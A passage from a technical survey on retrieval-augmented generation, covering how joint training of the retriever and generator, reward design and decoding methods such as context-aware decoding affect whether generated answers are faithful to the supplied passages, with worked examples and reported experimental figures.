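If a generator is supposed to follow its source, lower accuracy with misleading text isn't necessarily a fault. But the test doesn't measure faithfulness, because the misleading sentences only hint at an answer. For example, one question asks which illness most often resembles anxiety, and the right answer is an overactive thyroid. To suggest Addison's disease instead, a misleading sentence says that a long-lasting feeling of illness can look like anxiety. A model that picks Addison's disease has been influenced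 by that sentence, even though the sentence doesn't support the answer.

In a further experiment, the researchers updated only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers of the three smallest models. Training the attention layers gave accuracy 2 to 9 points higher with supporting sentences and 6 to 12 points lower with misleading ones. This is causal evidence that changing attention increases reliance on the input more than changing feed-forward layers does. It fits the general view that attention brings in the passage and feed-forward layers supply stored knowledge, though *ReDeEP* and *FACTUM* disagree about the details.

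### Does one explanation fit both results?

Goyal and colleagues found that training on passages can reduce a model's reliance on context, while Uzunoglu and colleagues found that it can increase it. Both results make sense if training strengthens reliance on whichever source reduces the loss more easily. That source is often the model's memory if its weights already encode the answer; otherwise, the passage is more useful.

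Most of the passages in the Qwen3 experiment were useful in this sense. Before fine-tuning, supporting sentences raised the 0.6B model's accuracy by 37 points and the 14B model's by 22. If the explanation is right, training should increase the smaller model's reliance on context more, and it did. We can measure reliance as the gap between accuracy with supporting sentences and accuracy with misleading ones. Training with supporting sentences rather than irrelevant ones widened this gap by 43 points for the 0.6B model and 18 points for the 14B model. Larger models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

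The results for irrelevant sentences support the same conclusion. Training with them narrowed the gap in all five models compared with the original model. The gap shrank most in the smallest model, from 45 to 22 points. The sentences couldn't help with the answer, so the models learned to give them less weight.

*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in translation and in turning questions into database queries. Four models were trained on inputs that included worked examples. Models trained with randomly chosen examples later gained little even from closely related ones. Training with similar examples made the models more likely to copy answers from the context, and they did worse when no close match was available. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

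The theory from Goyal and colleagues also predicts that a model will gradually memorise the answers to its training questions, so that it no longer needs even useful passages and comes to rely more on memory again. But the Qwen3 models went through their training questions five times and still ended up more reliant on context. The memorised answers may not have mattered because the test questions were new, or the training may have been too short for reliance on context to fall.

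Models don't always learn to rely on useful context, either. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on artificial tasks, with worked examples in the input. As the number of examples grew, models that transformed strings of letters or binary digits relied on them more, but models that learned simple digit arithmetic did not, presumably because learning the rule was as easy as using the examples.

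A generator can learn to ignore passages even when every training question comes with one. Developers need examples the model can't answer without the source, such as questions about invented companies or recent documents. But training only on such examples can make the model worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) describes fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Its responses also became shorter, but the scores fell even among responses of similar length.

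### Preferences, rewards and finished models

After supervised fine-tuning, many models learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Unlike maximum likelihood, it can teach a model to avoid an unfaithful response, but only if the people or models comparing the responses mark the faithful one as better.

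*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines summaries of sources whose claims conflict with what the model learned during alignment training. It reports that preference data can mark a faithful summary of such a source as the rejected response because the content seems harmful or unhelpful. In one controlled run, supervised fine-tuning produced a faithfulness gap of 8.7 percentage points, and DPO added another 11.5, even though the researchers had removed the safety data. Examples explicitly about safety therefore can't be the only cause. The paper also argues that later training with automatically checked rewards won't remove the gap unless some of the rewards measure faithfulness.

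In its reinforcement learning experiments, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that new evidence overrode familiar rules more easily than unfamiliar ones. Earlier work had suggested that the rules a model has seen most often should be the hardest to override.

Post-training, which covers all the stages after pretraining, can make a model more or less likely to answer from memory instead of from the text it is given. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Across six kinds of facts, post-training reduced how often Qwen3 models answered from memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points. In Ministral-3, a family of small models from Mistral, the instruction-tuned versions answered from memory 20.9 points more often than the versions without post-training,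 while the reasoning versions did so 5.0 points less often.

These differences suggest that the fall in Llama 2 7B's context reliance is one possible result of instruction tuning, and that the outcome depends on the developer's data and methods. The measurements also depend on how the question is worded. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording it, while keeping the false statement the same, could change how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. To find out how training has affected a generator, a developer therefore has to test it before and after training with several wordings, including the one the finished system will use.

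## What does training the selector and the generator together fix?

Joint training mainly improves the selector, which learns which passages help the generator produce the reference response without needing labels for the right passage. It can also make the generator draw more on its passages, because fewer training examples pair a response with a passage that doesn't fit it. But the usual objective doesn't measure whether the passage supports the response, and newer systems mostly reward correct answers, even when the generator didn't get them from the passage.

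### One objective for two models

If a dataset marks the right passage, developers can train the selector to pick it and the generator to respond from it. Joint training is useful when those labels are missing. Write q(z | x) for the probability that the selector gives to passage z. Lewis and colleagues trained RAG to maximise the log of the reference response's average probability, with each passage weighted by q:

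log p(y | x) = log Σ_z q(z | x) p(y | x, z)

In practice, the sum covers only the selector's top 5 or 10 passages, because running the generator on all 21 million would take far too long. Each passage contributes a share of the sum:

r(z) = q(z | x) p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

By the model's own estimates, r(z) is the probability that the response came from passage z. The gradient of the log of a sum is the gradient of the sum divided by the sum. The gradient of each product q × p is q × p times the gradient of log q + log p. Together, these give

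∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z r(z) × [∇ log q(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)]

The first term in the brackets trains the selector, the second trains the generator, and r(z) weights both. The selector computes q by scoring each passage and converting the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The gradient with respect to a passage's score is therefore r(z) − q(z | x).

Suppose the selector assigns about equal probability to the Harwick and Penmarrow passages, and the reference response gives the Harwick date, 1884. The likelihoods below are invented.

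| Passage | q(z \| x) | p(y \| x, z) | Product | r(z) | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Penmarrow | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The selector learns to favour the Harwick passage without a label, because the generator gives the response a higher probability with that passage. The generator trains on both passages, with weights of 0.8 for Harwick and 0.2 for Penmarrow. Training on the second passage teaches it to be unfaithful, because it learns to write 1884 from a passage about Penmarrow. The Penmarrow weight, r, shrinks as the selector improves, and is only about 0.03 when q for Harwick is 0.9.

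### What the likelihood doesn't teach

Suppose the full reference response is "It was built in 1884, and it is open to visitors". The first clause has a probability of 0.4 with the Harwick passage and 0.1 with the Penmarrow passage. Neither passage mentions visitors, so the second clause has a probability of 0.2 with either. Multiplying the two clauses' probabilities gives the same likelihoods as before, 0.08 with Harwick and 0.02 with Penmarrow.

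The remark's factor of 0.2 cancels out of r(z), so the remark has no effect on the selector. The generator still learns to produce it, because the weights r(z) add up to 1 and give the remark as much total weight in the generator's training as it would get with a single passage. Even with a perfect selector, the objective reduces to log p(y | x, z) for the right passage, which is the ordinary imitation objective, so the generator still learns to imitate unsupported reference responses.

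The one exception is when the collection also contains a passage that gives both the date and the opening hours. The whole response is more likely given that passage, so training shifts the selector towards it, and the remark then has support. This can't help with a wizard's personal experiences, since no Wikipedia passage describes them.

Parametric knowledge weakens the training signal to the selector. Suppose the generator can produce the Eiffel Tower's completion date without a passage, so that the reference response has a probability of 0.90 with the right passage and 0.80 with a wrong one. If q is 0.5 for each, the push is about 0.03, a tenth of the push in the Harwick example. If the generator's output doesn't depend on the passages at all, the likelihoods are equal, r(z) equals q(z | x), and the selector gets no training signal.

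Lewis and colleagues observed this effect within a single sentence. One version of their system can weight the passages differently for each token. When writing a quiz clue for "Hemingway", it put most of the weight on a passage about *The Sun Also Rises* as it wrote "Sun". After the first token of a title, the weights evened out, which suggested that the generator could complete the title without any particular passage. The same language model without retrieval also completed the title when given "The Sun".

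#### Selector collapse

In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, Lewis and colleagues found that the selector could *collapse*, retrieving the same documents whatever the input. The generator then learned to ignore the documents, and the system performed no better than the generator alone. They suggest the cause may be that stories don't need specific facts, or that long responses give the selector a less informative gradient.

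Joint training can get stuck with a generator that ignores its passages, because the selector then gets no training signal to choose better ones. A milder version of this may be harmless. On a set of web questions, the selector learned to fall back on a particular set of documents when retrieval was unlikely to help.

### Early gains from joint training

Comparing a trained selector with a frozen one directly measures what joint training adds. In the version of RAG that uses one passage per response, training the selector raised exact-match accuracy by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points on four sets of factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 44.0%. The selector had already been trained on labelled questions, so these gains come on top of supervised training. In the booking systems that Shen and colleagues tested, joint training added only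 about one point to recall.

These scores measure answer accuracy, but another experiment gives some evidence that the generator used its passages. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With Wikipedia from the matching year, the system named the right leader 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With Wikipedia from the other year, accuracy was 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. If the system had answered mainly from memory, changing the passages would have affected accuracy much less. The experiment did not include a separately trained generator for comparison, so joint training may not be the reason.

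*RetGen* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same objective to Reddit conversations and scientific abstracts, with 5.7 million Wikipedia documents as sources. Training raises the selector's score for a document if that document makes the reference response more likely than the retrieved documents do on average. Unlike RAG, RetGen also trains the network that turns documents into vectors, and it searches the collection again every 200 training steps.

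With the generator frozen, training the selector made it better at finding the Wikipedia page linked to a Reddit conversation, although its progress fluctuated. Training both together raised the Reddit replies' BLEU-4 score, which measures how many word sequences match the human replies, from 2.31 with a frozen selector to 2.52. METEOR, another overlap score, fell slightly. The replies also contained 5.2% of the important words that appeared in a retrieved document but not in the conversation, up from 4.3%. On the abstracts, BLEU-4 and this keyword score each rose by at most 0.1 percentage points.

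Human judges also preferred RetGen's Reddit replies to those of a similar model without documents. They found RetGen's reply more informative in 44.5% of pairs and the other model's in 27.7%. But they rated each reply on how informative, coherent and human-like it was, not on whether the documents supported it.

In a conversation about an anti-drug slogan in arcade games imported into North America from 1989 to 2000, RetGen retrieved a relevant article, which links the slogan to a war on drugs that President Nixon started in 1971. RetGen's reply suggested that a major reason for the slogan was that Nixon "was in charge during that period of history". Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of successfully using the document, and the keyword score would count "Nixon" as a success. But if "that period" means the years of the arcade games, the claim is false and the article doesn't support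 it.

They also describe errors of this kind, such as when the system was asked for the name of Barack Obama's grandfather and gave his father's name, which was in the same passage. The selector had found a relevant passage, but the generator took the wrong name from it.

### A guide that sees the response

In open conversation, many passages may suit a turn, but the dataset contains only one reply. If an apprentice says "I love lighthouses", a wizard could discuss Harwick, Penmarrow or the history of lighthouse keeping. If the reference response is about Harwick, the generator should assign it a low probability given the other passages, so that the Harwick passage can be identified. But RAG's objective also trains the generator to produce that response from whichever passages the selector retrieves.

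Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight*, separate these two roles with a *guide*, a second retriever that sees both the conversation and the reference response. The guide operates only during training, because a deployed system has no reference response. If g(z | x, y) is the guide's probability for a passage, the three models train together to maximise

Σ_z g(z | x, y) log p(y | x, z) − KL(g ‖ q)

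The first term trains the generator mainly on passages that the guide matches to the response. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guide's probabilities are from the selector's. Reducing it makes the selector favour the passages the guide favours, without seeing the response. The whole expression never exceeds log p(y | x), and equals it when g(z | x, y) = r(z). In the lighthouse example, guide probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give exactly log 0.05, the value of RAG's objective.

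The guide can search the whole collection for a passage that matches the response. On Wizard of Wikipedia, its top ten included the gold passage for 88.4% of turns, compared with 52.8% for a selector trained with RAG's objective. On almost half of the turns, then, the gold passage would have been missing from the selector's top ten and could not have been rewarded under RAG's objective, so the generator would have learned to produce the response from other passages. Training with the guide raised the selector's figure to 63.9%.

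The generator also drew more on its passages. The F1 overlap between its reply and the selector's top passage rose 2.7 points, from 18.6 to 21.3. The gain was 8 points when Paranjape and colleagues took the highest overlap among replies written from each of the top five passages. These figures measure shared words, so they don't show whether the passages support the replies' claims. Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge that better grounding doesn't guarantee correctness and that their overlap scores don't fully capture it.

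Their training method also lets developers adjust how much the generator relies on its passages. During training, some passages come from the guide and the rest from the selector. The larger the guide's share, the more the replies overlapped with the supplied passages. But a generator trained only on well-matched passages may rely too much on passages the selector chose by mistake, so Paranjape and colleagues increased the selector's share towards the end of training. They suggest less reliance for question answering, where the generator should ignore a passage that lacks the answer.

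#### Better selectors with worse answers

The same training doesn't always produce both a better selector and a better generator. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares RAG's objective, a guide-based method like Hindsight, and the paper's own method, JSA-RAG.

JSA-RAG also has a guide, but an extra step checks each passage it proposes by computing q(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / g(z | x, y) and comparing the result with the value for the previous passage. The step always accepts a passage with a higher value and sometimes accepts one with a lower value. Suppose the guide proposes Harwick and Penmarrow equally often. The algorithm accepts a move from Harwick to Penmarrow a quarter of the time, because 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25, and always accepts a move back. In the long run it spends 80% of its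 steps on Harwick, which matches r(z). The accepted passages serve as training labels for the selector, the generator and the guide.

The table gives results for two sets of factual questions and for DoQA, a set of conversations about subjects such as cooking and films. The selection rows show how often the right passage ranked first. For the factual questions, GPT-4o chose which passage counted as right.

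| Measure | Before joint training | RAG's objective | Guide | JSA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: selection | 33.3% | 36.0% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| TriviaQA: exact answers | – | 72.8% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Natural Questions: selection | 26.3% | 27.6% | 27.0% | 29.2% |
| Natural Questions: exact answers | – | 50.5% | 49.0% | 51.1% |
| DoQA: selection | 58.6% | 67.6% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| DoQA: F1 overlap with the human reply | – | 25.9 | 26.0 | 27.8 |

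All three methods improved selection without passage labels. On MS MARCO, a set of web questions, RAG's objective raised the share of questions with the right passage ranked first from 10.5% to 23.2%. This is strong evidence that joint training makes up for missing labels.

On TriviaQA, however, the guide-based method produced a better selector than RAG's objective did but gave slightly fewer correct answers. Cao and colleagues then froze each selector and trained only the generator, which now read ten passages at once. Accuracy with the guide-based selector rose from 72.3% to 75.5%, compared with 74.8% for the system trained with RAG's objective. Before the extra training, the generator had apparently not learned to make full use of the better selector's passages. Because the input format also changed, the extra training may not explain the whole gain.

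Most of these experiments kept the passage vectors fixed. When Cao and colleagues recomputed them every 100 steps on a collection of 68,000 passages, selection with RAG's objective improved from 39.0% to 47.8%. Recomputing the vectors for all of Wikipedia took six hours each time, so doing it that often was impractical. The study's response scores all measure matching answers or shared words, not whether the passages supported the responses.

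### Selecting by likelihood

A simpler approach uses the generator's likelihoods directly as labels for the selector. In *RE-RAG*, Kim and Lee (2024) train a small reranker so that its probabilities match each passage's share of the total likelihood. If two passages have likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.02, their targets are 0.8 and 0.2. On Natural Questions, their smallest version ranked a passage containing the answer first for 59.5% of questions, compared with 49.4% for the comparison retriever. A version of the reranker also helped models that had not been trained with it. Llama 3 70B's exact-match accuracy rose from 46.8% with the comparison retriever to 50.8% with the reranker.

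Their objective for the generator, however, adds up the log-likelihood of the answer for every passage instead of taking the log of a weighted average. Training therefore gives the Penmarrow and Harwick passages equal weight and teaches the generator to write 1884 from either one. This may make answers more accurate when the generator can recall them from memory, but it weakens the link between the answer and its source.

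*Diverse and Faithful Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Sequential Posterior Inference* uses the generator's likelihoods to choose a source sentence during training. A classifier first cuts the roughly 60 candidates to five, and the method then picks the one that makes the reference response most likely. Both this choice and the human wizard's choice serve as labels for the classifier. The method also infers a short vector that summarises the reference response and gives it to the generator along with the sentence. After training, the classifier picks the sentence and the model predicts the vector from the conversation.

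This paper has some of the best evidence on faithfulness because it doesn't rely only on overlap. One of its measures, FeQA, generates questions about the reply, answers them from the source and checks whether the answers agree. The table shows results on familiar topics for different numbers of sentences that the generator could choose from. With only one sentence, the wizard's choice was the only label.

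| Sentences considered during training | Selection accuracy | FeQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 40.4 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 40.7 |
| 5 | 36.2% | 49.2 |
| 10 | 36.4% | 48.0 |

Going from one sentence to five lowered selection accuracy slightly but raised the faithfulness score by almost nine points. A developer who looked only at selection accuracy would have chosen the least faithful version. The paper concludes that better selection doesn't guarantee better responses because the generator can still depart from its source.

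The results don't establish why faithfulness improved. The chosen sentences may have matched the reference responses better, leaving less for the generator to add. But the score barely changed between one sentence and three, then jumped at five, and differences between training runs could account for part of this uneven pattern. Refining the summary vector in five steps instead of none had a smaller effect, raising FeQA from 47.4 to 49.2.

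Human raters also scored, on a four-point scale, how well the source and the conversation supported the replies. The method averaged 3.66 on familiar topics and 3.65 on new ones, compared with 3.33 and 3.42 for an earlier system, KnowledGPT. The raters scored only 50 examples from each test set. The two systems also differ in more than their training objective, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of joint training.

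### Selection as part of the response

In GenKS, the dialogue system that Sun and colleagues built in 2023, one language model does both jobs. The input gives each sentence a number. The model first writes the number of the sentence it selects, then the reply. Its training loss is

loss = −log p(number | x) − log p(reply | x, number)

This objective needs a label that identifies the source sentence for each response. If a dataset has no labels, GenKS uses the sentence that shares the most words with the reference response. RAG's objective doesn't need these labels, which is one of its main benefits, but with GenKS the reply can draw on everything the model used to select the sentence.

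On familiar topics, writing the number first raised knowledge-F1, which measures a reply's overlap with the gold sentence, from 23.2 to 29.5. Supplying the correct number raised it to 74.2. Most of that second increase probably comes from selection. GenKS picks the gold sentence on 34.2% of turns, and if those turns scored 74.2, they alone would contribute 25.4 of the 29.5 points. Since knowledge-F1 compares every reply with the gold sentence, a reply that is faithful to a different sentence scores badly.

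Three experts also judged whether the replies were factual. GenKS averaged 0.89 out of 1 on familiar topics and 0.91 on new ones. A version of its underlying language model given no passages averaged 0.82 and 0.76. The experts checked the replies with Google, so the scores measure whether the replies were true, not whether the selected sentence supported them.

In one example, a user says that Budweiser tastes terrible and asks whether the system has ever had it. Given a sentence about where the beer is brewed, GenKS answers "Yes, I have" and adds that breweries around the world produce it. Given a sentence about the type of beer, it again answers "Yes, I have" and adds that Budweiser is an American-style pale lager. The supported part of the reply changes with the selected sentence, but GenKS falsely claims to have drunk the beer in both cases. Such claims are common in the human replies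 it imitates.

### Reinforcement learning and correct answers

Since 2025, several systems have used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The system tries out responses, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Some projects train separate models for selection and generation, while others train one model to search and answer. Their rewards include the following:

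- *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a query rewriter, a selector and a generator a shared reward, the F1 overlap between the final answer and the reference answer. The rewriter also gets a penalty for splitting the question into too many parts.
- *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has separate penalties for each part of the system. The rewriter loses 0.5 for writing more than four queries, the reranker loses 0.5 for listing a document twice or giving an invalid document number, and the answerer loses 1.0 for a response that is far too long.
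- *RouteRAG* (2025) gives 1 for an answer that exactly matches the reference and 0 for any other. In a second stage of training, the reward for a correct answer also depends on how long retrieval took.
- Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, give 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- *CoSearch* (2026) trains a search agent together with a document ranker. The agent's reward is the F1 score of its answer, or −0.2 if it doesn't follow the required format.
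- *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) also rewards the answer's F1 score. If that score is above zero, the model gets 0.1 for using more than two queries, and a bonus if the reference answer appears in the notes that merge its evidence.

None of these terms measures whether the passages support the answer. The bonus for merged notes comes closest, but the model writes those notes itself, so it could earn the bonus by adding an answer from memory to them.

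A reward for correct answers can even favour unfaithful ones. If a passage misprints the completion date of the Eiffel Tower as 1899, a generator that faithfully writes 1899 earns no reward, while one that ignores the passage and writes 1889 earns the full reward. If the passage doesn't give a date, an answer from memory earns the reward if it is correct. Abstaining and answering wrongly both earn 0, so the generator loses nothing by guessing.

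#### More correct answers, weaker citations

Song and colleagues measured both answers and citations for CoRAG, their system that combines a reranker with Llama 3 8B as the generator. They trained it on about 13,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, with one document per question. If the generator succeeds with a document, the reranker is more likely to treat that document as a good example. But the generator may have produced the answer from memory, so a document can get credit even if it didn't help.

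Song and colleagues then swapped the trained parts for the original ones. The table shows the percentage of responses that contain the reference answer.

| Reranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.8 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 49.7 |
| Jointly trained | Original | 66.3 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Original | Jointly trained | 70.1 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 56.1 |
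| Jointly trained | Jointly trained | 71.3 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 58.3 |

Most of the gain came from the generator. The new reranker changed the scores by less than one percentage point on its own, but added up to 2.7 points when paired with the new generator. Song and colleagues suggest that a generator that copes well with poor rankings gives the reranker a weaker training signal. This reinforcement-learning result parallels the earlier one, in which similar likelihoods produce only a small update to the selector.

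Joint training still seems to have helped the generator. When Song and colleagues trained only the generator, accuracy was at most 1.8 points above the original system's. They don't fully explain why the jointly trained generator was so much better, even when paired with the original reranker.

The citation results come from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need longer answers. Citation recall measures how many of the response's statements are supported by the passages it cites, and citation precision measures how many of the citations contribute to that support.

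| Generator | Correct answers | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages, no further training | 40.0 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| CoRAG | 45.8 | 54.9 | 48.9 |

CoRAG gave more correct answers than the untrained model, but its citations supported much less of what it wrote. We would expect this from a reward that counts only correct answers, though the comparison isn't a clean test of that explanation. The figures for the untrained model come from earlier work, and CoRAG never trained on ASQA or on questions with several answers. Its prompt also asks for a different response format, which could affect how often it attaches citations.

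The better-controlled comparison, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, mostly showed no clear change after such training. Rewarding correct answers may therefore leave a model's use of sources unchanged more often than it harms that use. Neither study suggests that rewarding correct answers is enough to teach a model to follow its evidence.

### What would a faithfulness reward change?

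Suppose A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the supplied passages support every claim and 0 otherwise. Abstentions count as faithful. The table compares three ways to reward replies to the question about the Eiffel Tower's completion date.

| Passage | Reply | A only | A + F | A × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date | Correct date | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Doesn't give the date | Correct date from memory | 1 | 1 | 0 |
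| Describes another tower | Accurate account of that tower | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't give the date | Abstention | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With A alone, a generator that has memorized the date earns the same reward whichever passage it receives, so the selector learns nothing from the question. Adding F gives the passage containing the date a higher reward than one without it, even though the generator gives the same answer with both. A faithfulness reward could therefore improve selection on questions where the generator's parametric knowledge makes A equal for good and bad sources.

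How developers combine the two rewards also matters. With A + F, a correct answer from memory, an irrelevant but faithful reply and an abstention all earn the same reward. If F had more weight, the system would earn more by describing the wrong tower than by answering correctly from memory. With A × F, only a correct and supported answer earns anything, so the system gets no reward unless the selector finds the evidence. But abstention then earns no more than a wrong guess, so developers would need a separate reward for declining when the passages are insufficient.

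A faithfulness reward would also discourage unsupported remarks. If developers add it to the likelihood objective, the two conflict whenever a reference response contains such a remark. For example, the likelihood objective trains the model to produce the unsupported remark "it is open to visitors", which the reward penalizes. Whether the model learns to make the remark depends on the relative weights of the two objectives, unless someone corrects the reference response first.

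These are predictions from the formulas, and the experiments above don't test them. In practice, a detector or a language-model judge has to estimate F, and both miss many unsupported additions. Under joint training, the generator can learn phrasing that the judge wrongly accepts, and the selector can learn to supply passages that make the judge's errors more likely. For example, if the judge misses errors in responses based on long passages, the selector can raise the reward by choosing longer passages without making the responses more faithful.

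## What makes the generator itself more faithful, and what does it cost?

Training the selector and the generator together doesn't usually reward the generator for writing responses that the passages support, so developers have to work on faithfulness separately. They can steer the generator while it writes, train it to follow its passages, teach it to abstain, or check and repair its finished response. Each of these methods has reduced unfaithful responses in at least some tests. But they can also make the system copy the source, refuse needlessly, leave out content, or follow passages that are wrong.

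### Control features

An early method, from *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, lets a model learn from Wizard of Wikipedia without imitating all its unsupported remarks. An NLI model judged that the source sentence implied only 23% of the human replies in the training data, so discarding the rest would have left few examples. Instead, the researchers put three labels in front of each example to describe its reference response:

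- whether it used the first person, as 44% of the replies did
- whether the share of its words that also appear in the source was high, medium or low
- whether the NLI model judged that the source implied it.

During training, the model learns what kind of response goes with each label. A reference response that mentions visitors to the Harwick lighthouse, for example, would carry the "not implied" label, so the model would learn to make such remarks mainly when given that label. When generating responses for users, the system always supplies the labels for no first person, high overlap and implied by the source.

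The researchers also tried resampling, in which the model writes up to ten replies and stops at the first one that passes all three checks. For each version of T5, three people rated each of 100 replies from 1 to 5. Every version received the gold sentence.

| Version of T5 | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Resampling only | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
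| Control features only | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Both | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The control features raised faithfulness by about one point and lowered relevance by about 0.2. When a user asked when a chemist had created a Chanel perfume, the uncontrolled model said the 1920s, while the controlled one copied out a whole sentence about flappers and the spirit of the decade. The 2022 audit found the same problem in many replies from a controlled GPT-2.

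Copying the source's words doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Given a sentence naming Michael Boehm as the creator of the George Foreman grill, a controlled GPT-2 still answered "yes" when the user asked whether Foreman had invented it. The reply then named Boehm, so it repeated the source's most important words while contradicting it.

### Context-aware decoding

Control features require training. Context-aware decoding (CAD), from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, works on a finished model by changing how it chooses each word. The model scores every candidate word twice, once with the passage in its input and once without, and combines the scores:

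adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the passage − α × score without the passage

A softmax then turns the adjusted scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to computing the following value for each word and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

p(with passage) × [p(with passage) / p(without passage)]^α

In the earlier example, the generator has written "It was built in 1884, and it is". The passage supports "31" as the next word, but not "open". Suppose the model gives the two words these probabilities.

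| Next word | With passage | Without passage | Ratio | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "31" | 45% | 5% | 9.0 | 76% | 93% |
| "open" | 55% | 95% | 0.58 | 24% | 7% |

A system that always picks the most likely word would normally write "open". With CAD it writes "31", because "31" is nine times as likely with the passage as without it.

Shi and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which answered that Argentina had won two World Cups even though the passage it was given listed three wins. To test such conflicts, they used passages in which a random name had replaced the right answer. Context-aware decoding (CAD) raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the altered passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the original passages, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 11B, an instruction-tuned model that had already trained on these questions, gained only 4 points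 on the altered passages and lost 3 on the originals.

Later results for CAD are mixed. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share of exact answers on *FaithEval* from 53.1% to 42.7%. On single-step questions from ConFiQA, another test with false passages, the share fell from 49.0% to 38.1%. Qwen3-8B gained 5 points on *FaithEval* and lost 2 on ConFiQA. The largest early gains came from models without instruction tuning, which ignored their passages much more often and so had more room to improve.

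CAD can fail because it favours any word that the passage makes more likely, even if the passage doesn't support it. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example in which the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage names Michael Gambon, and the model gives that answer with or without the passage. With CAD, it answers Richard Harris, the first actor.

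As an invented example, suppose a passage supports "Gambon" but also mentions the first actor, Harris. That mention raises the probability of "Harris" from 10% without the passage to 40% with it, while "Gambon" falls from 90% to 60%. Ordinary decoding would still follow the passage and answer "Gambon", but CAD with α = 1 gives "Harris" a probability of 80%.

Tao and Agrawal's alternative, NWCAD, keeps the prediction made without the passage if the passage barely changes it and the model is confident. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the passage, or a CAD-style method if that prediction is uncertain. This protects correct answers but can make them less faithful. When asked when the United States normalised relations with China, NWCAD kept the correct date from the model's memory, 1 January 1979, even though the passage mentioned only an announcement in 1978 and so didn't support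 that answer.

CAD and NWCAD both run the model twice for every word, which takes more computation. They also need the model's word scores, which some commercial services don't provide. Tao and Agrawal couldn't apply either method to GPT-5.2 for this reason.

### Faithful and expressive replies

CAD can also make conversation stilted, since it penalises words that the model would naturally use without the passage. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called CoDe that adds the two predictions together instead of subtracting one from the other:

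blended score = α × score with the passage + (1 − α) × score without the passage

CoDe recomputes α for every word. The passage gets more weight when the prediction made with it is more confident, or when that prediction differs more from the one made without it. With the researchers' preferred settings, α is 0.75 if the two predictions are identical.

Blending alone can make a response less faithful. In the lighthouse example, an α of 0.8 raises the probability of "open" from 55% to 68%. CoDe therefore adds a second step that reranks the most likely words, favouring words whose internal vectors resemble those of a word in the passage and words that attend strongly to the passage.

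The table compares three ways for Llama 2 7B to choose words on *FaithDial*. "Use of its own words" is higher when a reply draws on the passage without copying long stretches of it.

| Method | Replies judged faithful | Fit with the conversation | Use of its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word | 86.9% | 57.3 | 30.0 |
| CAD | 90.4% | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 57.6 | 29.9 |

CoDe matched CAD's faithfulness and avoided most of its loss of expressiveness. On 200 examples, human annotators preferred CoDe's replies for creativity 5.5 times as often as CAD's. The reranking step accounts for the gain in faithfulness. When CoDe ran without it, the judge rated 85.5% of replies faithful, slightly fewer than with ordinary decoding.

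The improvement was smaller in larger models. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the largest model tested, the share of replies judged faithful rose only from 91.9% to 92.6%. The percentages are also doubtful, because on a second measure, a support score from an NLI model, the Llama replies written with CoDe averaged just 32.4 out of 100. Both measures are higher with CoDe than with ordinary decoding, but neither reliably shows how many unsupported claims remain.

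### Training against unfaithful responses

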